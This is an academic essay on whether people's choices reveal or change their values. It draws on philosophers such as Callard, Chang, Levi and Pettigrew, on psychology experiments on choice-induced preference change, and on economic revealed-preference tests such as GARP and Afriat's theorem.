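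Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, sets out a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't follow from them, she can't claim the change as her own doing. Callard argues that approving of a value from a higher level doesn't resolve the dilemma. Nora might conclude, after reviewing everything else she cares about, that she ought to value music, but that conclusion is not the same as valuing music.

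Callard escapes the dilemma by arguing that in aspiration the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, rather than the other way around, as people normally assume. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and keeps correcting her idea of that person as she learns more. Callard accepts that Nora's present desires, not her future self, cause everything she does. She claims only that one has to judge whether those desires succeed or fail by reference to a musician who doesn't exist yet.

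Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) introduces a new kind of reason, called "proleptic" or anticipatory, to explain how an aspirant can act for a reason she doesn't fully grasp. Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) presents her standard case, which involves two students in a music appreciation class. One wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. The other also wants a good grade, but would refuse any shortcut that earned it without helping her to appreciate music. She doesn't yet appreciate it, so she has to force herself through symphonies and promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer. Part of her reason, such as the grade, appeals to the person she is now, and part belongs to the person she is trying to be.

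An observer who recorded her evenings would find that she avoids symphonies unless somebody bribes her, and might reasonably conclude that she doesn't like them. The observer would be right about her tastes but seriously misled about her aims. To see the aim, the observer would need to know which shortcuts she turned down, or wait a few years. A single dramatic choice is unlikely to help because, as Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration*, Callard treats the moment of decision as one step in a much longer process.

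Waiting has its own problem, because aspirants can fail. Callard describes her career as a classicist as "brief and doomed", so she never became the classicist whose values were supposed to make sense of her efforts. She could answer that other classicists did exist and that she was trying to value what they valued. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's examples involve established values with people to imitate. In such cases, an observer can learn a lot about where an aspirant is heading by studying the people she admires, but this helps less when someone is trying to value what nobody has valued before.

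Callard denies that an aspirant's values are stable over the record of choices. She also denies that the choices leave those values unaffected, since the student comes to care by choosing to listen. She objects to a fixed rule of change if the rule is a higher-level standard already present in the student, but not if it is a causal law.

### Does an aspirant just have a second-order desire?

An obvious reply to Callard is that the student already wants to want music more than she does, which is an ordinary desire. Her choices reveal that second-order desire, and we don't need a new kind of reason to explain them.

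Katsafanas defends a broader version of this reply with his own history as a runner. He used to detest running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind, got him outdoors and gave him a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he found new things to like, such as staying on course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. At each point he had enough ordinary reasons to run, though those reasons changed as he did. He also sees no mystery in two considerations merging into one reason. An athlete who wants to win, but against opponents he might lose to, has a single ordinary reason to look for a good match. Katsafanas doesn't think it matters that the student can't say much about why music is valuable, since most people know only part of what they are doing and why.

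Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard makes aspirants too ignorant. She says they partly grasp the value, but in his view she forgets this when she builds her theory. The music student must have heard something in music that drew her in, and wanting more of it is reason enough to take the class. Wolfson compares the student to the lover of wisdom in Plato's *Symposium*, who is neither wise nor ignorant and pursues wisdom because he has had a taste of it.

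Callard answers that a desire explains only the pursuit of its own satisfaction. A mild liking for music gives someone a reason to listen occasionally, but it doesn't explain why she would work at liking it more. A second-order desire to love music would explain that work, but we would then have to explain why she has that desire. If she wants to love music in order to impress people, she is cultivating herself to serve a value she already holds. If she wants to love it because it is worth loving, her second-order desire depends on a value she can't yet see clearly, and that dependence is what Callard set out to explain.

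Katsafanas and Wolfson seem right that ordinary reasons are enough to explain why the student goes to class. But an observer who calls her motive a second-order desire still doesn't know what she will come to value. "She wants to love music" is true whether she ends up devoted to Bach, to jazz or to conducting a school choir. Her decision to enroll can't reveal which of these she will care about, because she doesn't care about any of them yet.

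### Options on a par

Chang argues that a choice can itself transform the person who makes it, and she thinks most of these writers look for the transformation in the wrong place. Paul and Ullmann-Margalit attribute it to something that happens after the choice, such as the birth of a child. Chang's account is the most detailed version of the idea that choosing helps to make a value.

She starts from options that are "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. If two options are equal, a slight improvement to one should make it the better choice. So if having a child and staying childless were equal for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny should settle the matter in favor of having a child. For many people it wouldn't. It would also be odd to decide by tossing a coin, which would be fine if the options were equal.

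When options are on a par, the reasons that the world provides, which Chang calls given reasons, don't settle which to choose. Chang thinks a person can then commit to some feature of one option, such as the bond between parent and child, and that the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Someone who makes that commitment now has most reason to become a parent, which she did not have before, and in that respect she is a different person.

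Chang holds that commitments create reasons only where given reasons don't settle the matter. This answers the objection that a mafioso could give himself a good reason to shoot someone in the kneecaps just by deciding to do it, because given reasons already rule that out. A harder objection concerns what prompts the commitment. If Nora commits to music because of something she finds in it, then that thing already counted with her, and if nothing prompts her, it is hard to see how committing differs from tossing a coin. Chang could accept that music already counted and reply that Nora lacked a reason to rank it above her job. On this view, committing adds weight to something that already had some.

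Commitment is hard to observe, however. Chang says that people can also "drift" into an option by following the crowd or "plump" for one arbitrarily, and from outside these can look exactly like committing. Later choices would help somewhat. Someone who plumped for the firm might well plump for the conservatory next year, while someone who committed to the firm should turn the conservatory down even if it offered a small scholarship. But Nora would also turn it down if she had preferred the firm all along. To rule that out, the observer would need evidence that a record of her final choice doesn't contain, such as months beforehand in which small improvements to either option left her just as undecided.

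Chang's theory also covers small choices. If a beach holiday and a mountain holiday are on a par, someone who commits to the beach becomes, to that small extent, a beach person. On her view, then, commitments change the chooser's values, so those values are not stable over a record of choices that includes a commitment. She also denies that any fixed rule determines which option a person will commit to, although the priority of given reasons limits the possibilities. *Abortion Restrictions and Formative Autonomy* defends a similar idea about decisions to continue or end a pregnancy, arguing that choosing for oneself sometimes means creating one's preferences as well as discovering them.

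### Choosing without settling the conflict

The American philosopher Isaac Levi would have warned observers against all three answers. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argued that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values, and that acting doesn't resolve it. Dewey, by contrast, thought that choosing turns competing preferences into a single one.

He represented such a person by a set of rankings instead of one. Each ranking resolves the conflict in a way the person hasn't ruled out, and an option is admissible if it comes top on at least one of them. In one of his examples, an office manager wants a secretary who is good at both typing and shorthand but hasn't decided how much each matters. Suppose Jane scores 100 for typing and 0 for shorthand, Dolly scores 0 and 100, and Lilly scores 40 for each. If the manager gives typing a weight of *w* and shorthand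 1 − *w*, Jane is worth 100*w*, Dolly is worth 100(1 − *w*), and Lilly is always worth 40. Either Jane or Dolly is always worth at least 50, so Lilly never comes top when all three apply. But Lilly comes top against Jane alone when *w* is below 0.4, and against Dolly alone when *w* is above 0.6.

A manager might therefore hire Lilly over Jane one week and over Dolly the next, then refuse to consider Lilly when all three apply. The manager's values are the same throughout, though an observer looking for one ranking would find the choices baffling or suspect that the manager's tastes had changed. When several options are admissible, Levi allowed people to use a secondary consideration, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. The choice then shows which consideration they used, but not that they thought the option best.

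Nora, too, might have been divided between music and rest throughout the twenty evenings, with tiredness settling the choice in the first ten and the neighbours' absence settling it in the second ten. Levi thought that people can revise their values and resolve conflicts through inquiry, so he didn't believe that values must be stable over the record. But his theory allows values to stay stable, to be unaffected by the choice, or to change by a fixed rule. He denies that the chooser has a single ranking to begin with, an assumption that usually accompanies all three kinds of fixity. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) raise a related doubt about Paul's cases, asking whether people have any preferences to decide from.

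### Giving each self a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that people's values change and that their choices can change those values, but he thinks expected utility theory can handle this. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who must decide together. The chooser gives each self a weight, multiplies each self's utility for an option by that weight, and adds up the results. When the outcome is uncertain, she also multiplies by the probabilities.

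Suppose Nora is fairly sure how each option would change her. The numbers below show how much she values each option now and how much she would value it after taking it.

| | Conservatory | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nora at eighteen | 8 | 3 |
| Nora now | 4 | 6 |
| Nora in ten years | 9 | 7 |

If only her present self counts, she should stay at the firm, by 6 to 4. Suppose she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. The conservatory then scores 0.8 + 2.4 + 2.7 = 5.9 and the firm scores 0.3 + 3.6 + 2.1 = 6.0, so she should still stay. If she moves a tenth of the weight from her present self to her future one, the conservatory wins by 6.4 to 6.1. She resigns because she gives more weight to her future self, even though each self still rates the two options as it did before.

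An observer who assumed that Nora was following her present preferences would wrongly conclude that she now values music more than her job. Offering her the same course in a form that didn't change her tastes would reveal the mistake. Her future self would then rate the options at 4 and 6, as she does now, and she would turn the course down by 5.7 to 4.4. A woman who already preferred music would accept. But hardly anyone gets such an offer, and the resignation alone fits both explanations.

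Even with much more data, the observer couldn't infer the weights separately from the utilities. Doubling the weight on future Nora has the same effect on the sum as doubling all of future Nora's utilities, so the observer can't tell whether Nora gives her future self a lot of weight or expects to care very intensely. Distinguishing the two requires a common scale for different selves' utilities, which choices don't provide.

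Regret is poor evidence too. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the book bad and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, but her regret won't show that she went against the values she held when she chose.

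Pettigrew's proposal doesn't require values to be stable over the record or unaffected by the choice, but it does require weights. Nora's weights express how much she thinks she owes to the girl who wanted to play and to the musician she might become. Pettigrew doesn't claim that rationality dictates one correct set, so they are partly up to her. She needs only her current weights to make this decision, but an observer who wants to use her resignation to predict her next big choice has to assume that her weights will stay the same until then or know how they will change.

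The weights Nora gives her different selves might well change. Ten years of concerts could teach her to live for the evening's performance and stop worrying about who she will be at sixty. She could try to allow for this by weighting her selves' different ways of weighting, but those new weights could change too, and she would need another set above them. At some level she has to stop and use the weights she has. An observer also has to stop somewhere, and whatever they hold constant is treated in the inference as the fixed part of Nora's character.

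## Do choices in fact change what people value?

It is hard to measure how resigning affected Nora because nobody can see how she would have turned out if she had stayed at the firm. Psychologists have mostly studied much smaller choices, between posters, holidays or snacks, which they can repeat with hundreds of people. Even then, they have struggled to tell whether choosing something changes how much people like it or reflects a preference they already had. If Nora says she likes the cello more after a month of practice, the practice may have changed her, or she may have practised because she already liked it more than her earlier answers suggested. For about fifty years, psychologists relied on an experiment that could not separate these two explanations.

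### Brehm's free-choice experiment

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate some household appliances, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the appliance they chose and fall for the one they rejected, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. If Nora rates a toaster and a lamp 6 each, picks the toaster, and then rates the toaster 7 and the lamp 5, the spread is 2.

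Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation. Nora is uncomfortable about the lamp's good points and the toaster's bad ones, and she relieves the discomfort by adjusting her opinion of both. The psychologist Daryl Bem thought that people work out their own preferences much as they work out other people's, by looking at what they do. Nora sees that she took the toaster and concludes that she must like it. On either account, the choice affects her preferences. Dozens of later experiments found the same spread.

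### How ratings can spread when preferences stay the same

Suppose Nora is in a hurry and rates two concert recordings 7 out of 10 each, though her settled opinion is that one deserves 8 and the other 6. When she has to choose between them, she takes the one she prefers nine times out of ten. When she rates them again later, her ratings average 8 and 6. The spread, meaning the chosen recording's rating minus the other's, then averages 2 if she chose the one she prefers and −2 if she didn't. The expected spread is therefore 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, although her opinion never changed.

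In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, tried to prove that this happens generally. They assumed that ratings are right on average but not perfectly accurate, and that people's choices at least partly follow their preferences. Call the item someone first rates higher A and the other B, and call the gap between the ratings *D*. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If preferences haven't changed, the second ratings should on average put A above B by the same gap, *D*.
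2. Some people choose A and others choose B. Those who choose A probably like it more, relative to B, than those who choose B.
3. The second gap averages *D* over everyone, so it must be larger than *D* among those who chose A and smaller than *D* among those who chose B.
4. For people who chose A, the spread is the second gap minus *D*, which is positive. For people who chose B, it is *D* minus the second gap, which is also positive.
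5. So the average spread is positive even if nobody's preferences changed.

The first step is wrong because a large first gap is often partly a mistake, which the second ratings tend to correct, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi pointed out in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015). In their example, ratings can miss the truth by at most one point, and someone rates two items 0 and 5 when the true values are 1 and 4. The second gap averages 3, not 5, so if the person chooses the higher-rated item, as people usually will, the expected spread is negative. Chen and Risen's theorem is therefore false as they stated it. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that it holds when the first two ratings are equal, as in Nora's case, and they agree that the experiment is flawed.

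Alós-Ferrer and Shi also argue that the older results are still some evidence that choices change preferences. If preferences never changed, some experiments should have found negative spreads, yet researchers have consistently reported positive ones. This argument is weakened by the fact that experimenters usually offered people items with similar ratings, to make the choice difficult. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own simulations, close ratings produce a positive spread even when preferences stay fixed.

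Brehm had a comparison group, who rated the items twice without choosing between them. This didn't solve the problem, because researchers usually dropped anyone who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of choosers on average. Those people were the most likely to reverse their ratings the second time, and people like them stayed in the comparison group.

The same mistake can occur without any ratings. In a 2007 experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the one they had rejected and a third. They picked the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. Chen and Risen pointed out that a child can rank three stickers in six ways, three of which put the chosen sticker above the rejected one. In two of those three, the third sticker also ranks above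 the rejected one. So a child whose tastes never changed should pick the rejected sticker about a third of the time, not half.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and ran the experiment on them 10,000 times. The simulated ratings of the chosen and rejected options moved apart after difficult choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. Psychologists had regarded this pattern as a sign of dissonance, because they thought an easy choice leaves little to feel uncomfortable about.

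### Experiments that remove the artefact

The simplest remedy is to change the order of the steps. Chen and Risen had eighty students rank fifteen art prints and choose between their seventh and ninth. Half chose before ranking the prints again, and half chose afterwards. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. In the second, they moved apart by 1.75 places, although these students hadn't chosen yet and didn't know they would. Most of the apparent effect of choosing therefore reflected what the students already liked, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

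Perhaps the students hadn't cared enough, since they had only a small chance of receiving the print they chose. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen guaranteed a hundred students the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Another remedy is to use a choice that can't express a preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen showed only nonsense strings of letters, for two thousandths of a second, so tastes couldn't have guided the choices. Afterwards, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen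 for them.

Early attempts to pool the corrected experiments found a modest effect, usually expressed as Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary). Izuma and Murayama combined four results and got 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained it. This is good evidence that choosing between similar things changes how people rate them.

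It is much less clear that the change lasts. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves. The experiment included a comparison condition in which people chose after the final rating, as Chen and Risen recommend. Izuma and Murayama object that those choices came three years later than the others, so the two sets of choices may not have been equally noisy. They add that the researchers reported no significant difference between the two conditions at three years.

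Economists have a further reason for doubt, because they care about what people choose rather than how they rate things. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing a lottery makes people more likely to choose it again, using lotteries that paid real money. Each person first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse, such as one with a lower chance of the same prize. The researchers randomly assigned the better or worse alternative, so they could control whether people chose or rejected the target without deceiving anyone. Each person then chose between the target and a new lottery, in eight such pairs. Among the 586 people who had followed the obvious choices, those who had chosen the targets picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

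The researchers planned the test and its analysis in advance and had enough participants to detect a fairly small effect, so the result should be taken seriously. But in the first round, participants only chose between more money and less, which took no thought. If preferences shift because people weigh up two attractive options, that choice shouldn't shift them. The experiment with invisible holiday destinations doesn't fit this explanation well, since those participants had nothing to weigh up either. The results may differ because a holiday leaves more room for imagination than a lottery with stated odds, or because a rating is easier to influence than a choice about money.

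### Shifts during deliberation

In Brehm's experiment, people rate things before and after they choose, so nobody can tell when the change happened. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, also asked for ratings at the moment of choice. They had 178 people rate a hundred snacks on a hundred-point scale from "hate" to "love", choose within fifty pairs, and rate the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on a snack. A second group rated both snacks in each pair with sliders and then clicked on one. A third group only set the sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

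At the moment of choice, the chosen and rejected snacks were 4.0 points further apart than at the start for people who set the sliders and clicked, and 6.5 points for people who only set the sliders. Much of the shift had therefore happened before anyone reported a choice. Between half and two thirds of it had disappeared by the final ratings, when the snacks were about 2 points further apart than at the start in all three groups. Larger shifts also went with quicker and more confident choices, which suggests that exaggerating the difference helps people decide.

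The 6.5 figure is probably too high. People in that group could choose a snack only by setting its slider above the other, so a slip of the hand that pushed one slider higher also determined which snack counted as chosen. The 4.0 figure is more reliable because those people clicked on their choice separately, although the click usually matched the sliders. Lee and Holyoak also simulated people with fixed preferences and concluded that noise alone couldn't explain their results.

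If they are right, a choice is quite good evidence of what someone prefers while choosing, and somewhat worse evidence of what the person preferred before or will prefer soon after. This fits fairly well with Dewey's view that deliberation turns several competing preferences into one. But Dewey was thinking of decisions about how to live, and here the preferences begin to separate again within an hour.

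A change in preference may not involve any change in values. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, imagine someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't decide it, so she thinks about her health and takes the orange. Later she rates the orange higher because health is still on her mind. Her ranking has changed, but she may have cared just as much about her health before the choice. An observer trying to infer her values would be better off knowing what she was thinking about than adding a term to a model for the effect of choosing.

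Preferences can also drift over a series of choices. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which thirty people said how much they would pay for each of sixty snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. Some pairs came up twice, and people were more likely to choose the same snack both times when fewer choices came in between. If they had been choosing from a fixed ranking with random error, the number of choices in between would have made little difference, so their preferences were not stable even within a single session.

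The researchers then tried a simple fixed rule for how values change. After each choice, they added a set amount to the value of the chosen snack and subtracted the same amount from the rejected one. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents, and the updated values predicted people's choices better than their stated prices did. This doesn't prove that choosing changed the values. If the stated prices were inaccurate, each choice would help to correct them, as Chen and Risen argued. The repeated pairs are stronger evidence of change, but the researchers suggest that the cause may be a lasting frame of mind. Someone who notices a craving for salt while looking at one packet of crisps may go on choosing salty things for a while.

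### Military service and other large choices

Almost all the controlled evidence is about changes as small as two points on a scale for rating snacks, which is not a change of character. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to become priests or parents, so the best alternative is to measure people before they take different paths and again some years later.

Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, followed young German men for six years, at a time when such men had to do either military or civilian service and could choose between them. They first measured the men's personalities at school, before either kind of service. The men who went into the army were already lower in agreeableness (roughly, warmth and willingness to cooperate), less prone to worry, and less open to new experiences. After training, the recruits were also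 less agreeable than the comparison group, and the difference was still there five years later. Jackson described the changes as small, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

Part of the difference in agreeableness was there before these men joined the army, and their lower openness had helped lead them to join. Someone who met them only after their service would probably have attributed all of these differences to the army. That would repeat the mistake in Brehm's experiment on a larger scale, by treating what led people to choose as a result of the choice. The British Psychological Society reports that the men's other traits changed in much the same way whichever service they chose. The researchers therefore think that much of the maturity people credit to military training comes simply from being a young adult.

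The comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Many of the men in civilian service looked after sick or elderly people, which may have made them more agreeable, so the army's effect on its recruits may account for only part of the gap. As with Paul's prospective parents, any change probably came from the experience that followed the decision, in this case months of training, rather than from the decision itself.

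Values show a similar mixture. In 2014 the psychologist Anat Bardi and her colleagues followed new police recruits, business and psychology students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives near the start, which suggests that they had chosen those lives partly because of their values. The researchers found clearer signs of later change among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. This gives some support to the philosophers who expect large choices to transform people more than small ones do.

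Psychologists distinguish two kinds of stability over longer periods: people can keep their places relative to each other, so that the most anxious person in a group is still the most anxious ten years later, or the group's average can stay the same. In 2022 Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined several hundred longitudinal studies of personality and found that people's relative positions become steadier through childhood and adolescence but hardly any steadier after about twenty-five. They also found that people on average become more mature as young adults. A class of students could therefore change considerably while keeping the same order. That change would mislead an observer who assumed stable values more than one who knew how people usually change at that age.

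Major life events seem to change people less than one might expect. In 2024 Janina Bühler and colleagues pooled longitudinal studies covering more than 100,000 people and found only small average changes in personality around events such as marriage, divorce and starting a job. Economists have found something similar for patience. In a study published in 2015, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger spent two years offering about 1,400 people choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. The overall pattern of answers hardly changed. Some individuals answered differently the second time, but this had no clear connection with changes in their income, employment or family.

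These averages could miss people who are transformed. If parenthood makes one person more patient and another less, the average may not move. The questionnaires also mostly measure broad tendencies, such as how much people worry or how orderly they are. A woman could give the same answers at twenty and thirty even if she had come to care about music, religion or her children in a way she couldn't have imagined at twenty. So the longitudinal evidence supports the view that a person's character, meaning their broad dispositions, is fairly stable, but it is a poor test of whether their more specific values have changed.

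### Kidney patients and changes of mind

One might expect moral judgements to be more stable than tastes in snacks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes, and how much the patient drank before falling ill. Each session contained sixty decisions, and six cases came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

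People changed their answers to the repeated cases about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less steady when the features were more evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes weren't just random, since they depended on how difficult people found the case. But the pattern is also compatible with noise, because someone with a fixed ranking who makes occasional random errors would reverse more of the close decisions, where a small error is enough to change the choice.

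To look for real changes of judgement, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then applied each pair of models to thousands of new cases and measured how often the results agreed, after allowing for chance. Occasional slips should make a person's answers inconsistent but leave the estimated weights much the same, whereas coming to think that drinking shouldn't count should change the weights.

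Models from sessions further apart did agree less, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then divided people by whether their answers and their models were steadier than the median:

| | Steady model | Unsteady model |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut. Simple noise is most plausible for the 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models, who gave different answers to the same case while still weighing many features in much the same way.

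The 153 people whose answers and models were both unsteady are the hardest to interpret. Their estimated weights changed a great deal, perhaps because they kept changing their minds about what matters. But each model is based on only sixty answers, and if those answers are erratic, the estimated weights will fluctuate even if the person's values don't. That would also help explain why unsteady answers and unsteady models so often went together.

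A better test is whether predictions get worse with time. If people have fixed values and make errors at a constant rate, a model trained on their first session should predict their choices as well in the fifth session as in the second. For the 153 unsteady people, the prediction error rate rose with the number of decisions since training in three of the four sessions the researchers used. So these people were probably changing in some way, although growing carelessness would raise the error rate just as changing values would.

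Keswani and colleagues conclude that even a long record of choices doesn't show why someone changed, so researchers will also have to ask people for their reasons. Those reasons would matter to anyone deciding which of a person's answers an AI system should follow. They would also help with the problem left by Brehm's experiment. If a participant says she no longer thinks a patient's past drinking should count, that is evidence of a changed judgement that her choice of patient couldn't provide. She might be wrong about her own reasons, but the researchers could check by giving her new cases in which the patients differ only in their past drinking.

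## What do tests of revealed preference assume about stable tastes?

The researchers who studied kidney allocation had to fit a statistical model to each person's answers before they could look for changes of mind. Economists have an older test that needs no such model. They list what someone bought and at what prices, then check whether a single ranking could have produced every purchase. If none could, the person did not always take the best affordable option by one unchanging ranking. Working out why is much harder, and someone whose tastes changed may still pass the test.

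### Samuelson's comparison of costs

Samuelson used prices to work out what a shopper had turned down. If Nora spends £8 on one bundle of goods when another would have cost her £4, she has revealed a preference for the one she bought. Samuelson turned this into a consistency rule, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks bundle A when she can afford a different bundle B must never pick B when she can afford A.

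Suppose that in January tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and Nora buys four packets of coffee. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys four packets of tea. With tea listed first, she buys (0, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 0) at prices (2, 1).

| | Cost of (0, 4) | Cost of (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| January, prices (1, 2) | £8, bought | £4 |
| February, prices (2, 1) | £4 | £8, bought |

In each month she paid £8 for one bundle when she could have had the other for £4, which breaks the weak axiom.

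This is a contradiction only if Nora prefers more to less. Otherwise she might be indifferent between all bundles, which would fit any record of purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Suppose she does prefer more. In January her £8 would also have bought (4, 2), so she ranks (0, 4) at least as high as (4, 2). She ranks (4, 2) above (4, 0), because it contains the same tea plus some coffee. So she ranks (0, 4) above (4, 0). In February her £8 would also have bought (2, 4), so the same reasoning puts (4, 0) above (0, 4), and no single ranking fits both months.

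### Longer cycles and Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it misses some contradictions. Suppose Nora buys a single packet each week for £2, at these prices:

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2, bought | £1 | £3 |
| Week 2 | £3 | £2, bought | £1 |
| Week 3 | £1 | £3 | £2, bought |

Over three weeks, a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for tea over coffee, then for coffee over cocoa, then for cocoa over tea. No two of these choices contradict each other because, for example, she couldn't afford a packet of tea when she bought coffee. But the three preferences together form a cycle.

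A record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain of revealed preferences, however long, leads back to where it started with at least one strict preference along the way. If *p*ₜ is the prices at purchase *t* and *x*ₜ is the bundle bought, then *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what bundle *x*ₛ would have cost at those prices. Purchase *t* reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ if *x*ₛ would have cost no more than *x*ₜ, and a strict preference if it would have cost less.

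In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this is all there is to check. A finite set of purchases fits one well-behaved utility function, meaning a continuous one on which more is always better and extra amounts never become more valuable as they pile up, exactly when it satisfies GARP. An equivalent condition is that someone can find a number *u*ₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

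*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at *t*, and λₜ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the shopper then. For Nora's coffee and tea, the January prices give *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 4λ₁ and the February prices give *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 4λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Afriat's theorem assumes stable tastes because it uses a single utility function to rank every bundle on every date. The value of a pound can still differ from month to month.

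### What a failure shows

Nora may have stopped liking coffee at the end of January. Or she may have picked up the wrong packets, taken a high price as a sign of quality, or bought the coffee for a guest. Crawford (2009) notes in *Habits Revealed* that when a record of choices fails a test of this kind, the test alone can't explain why.

If tastes can change without limit between purchases, any record of purchases can be explained, so there is nothing to test. With one purchase a month, an economist can always suppose that Nora ranked bundles by their cost at that month's prices. In January, she would have valued each tea at 1 and each coffee at 2, so nothing she could buy for £8 would have scored higher than her four coffees. In February, she would have valued each tea at 2 and each coffee at 1. Several purchases a month at different prices would be more informative. If one ranking fitted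 all of January's purchases and another fitted all of February's, but no ranking fitted both months, a change of taste would be a better explanation than a mistake.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Unlike two statements, two acts can't contradict each other by themselves. In one of his examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. An observer who lists her options as "an apple" and "nothing" will find that she chose nothing when she could have had an apple, and an apple when she could have had nothing. That breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, yet both times she wanted to have an apple without taking the last one.

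An economist can remove the conflict by listing "the last apple" as a separate option, but Sen's point is that this requires knowing about her manners. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) responded in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* by building such norms into the theory of rational choice. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) questions Sen's claim that every formal rule of consistency has exceptions, but supports his view that such rules are binding only given some assumption about what the chooser prefers. Sen accepted in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* that there are practical reasons to keep using the rules.

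Sen's argument seems right, and it applies directly to Nora. Her purchases conflict if she wanted the same things in both months, but if her wants changed, they are no more inconsistent than buying a coat in January and sandals in July. So economists who call her inconsistent have already assumed that her aims stayed the same.

### How changed tastes can pass

Now suppose that tea and coffee always cost £1 a packet. Nora spends £4 a month on tea, then gets a pay rise, goes off tea and spends £8 a month on coffee. She couldn't have afforded eight packets of coffee before, so her earlier purchases don't show whether she preferred them to four packets of tea. Her record passes the test, and Afriat's theorem guarantees a single utility function on which she buys tea when poor and coffee when rich.

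Many real records pass about as easily. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measured how demanding GARP is by the share of all possible ways to spend the money that satisfy it. In their illustration with two budgets and two goods, that share is 40/49, or about 82 per cent. With a third good it rises to about 95 per cent. They proved that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. To violate GARP, a shopper has to concentrate her spending in one period on goods that were relatively cheap in another. When there are many goods, very few ways of dividing the money are that lopsided, just as very few long series of coin tosses come out nearly all heads.

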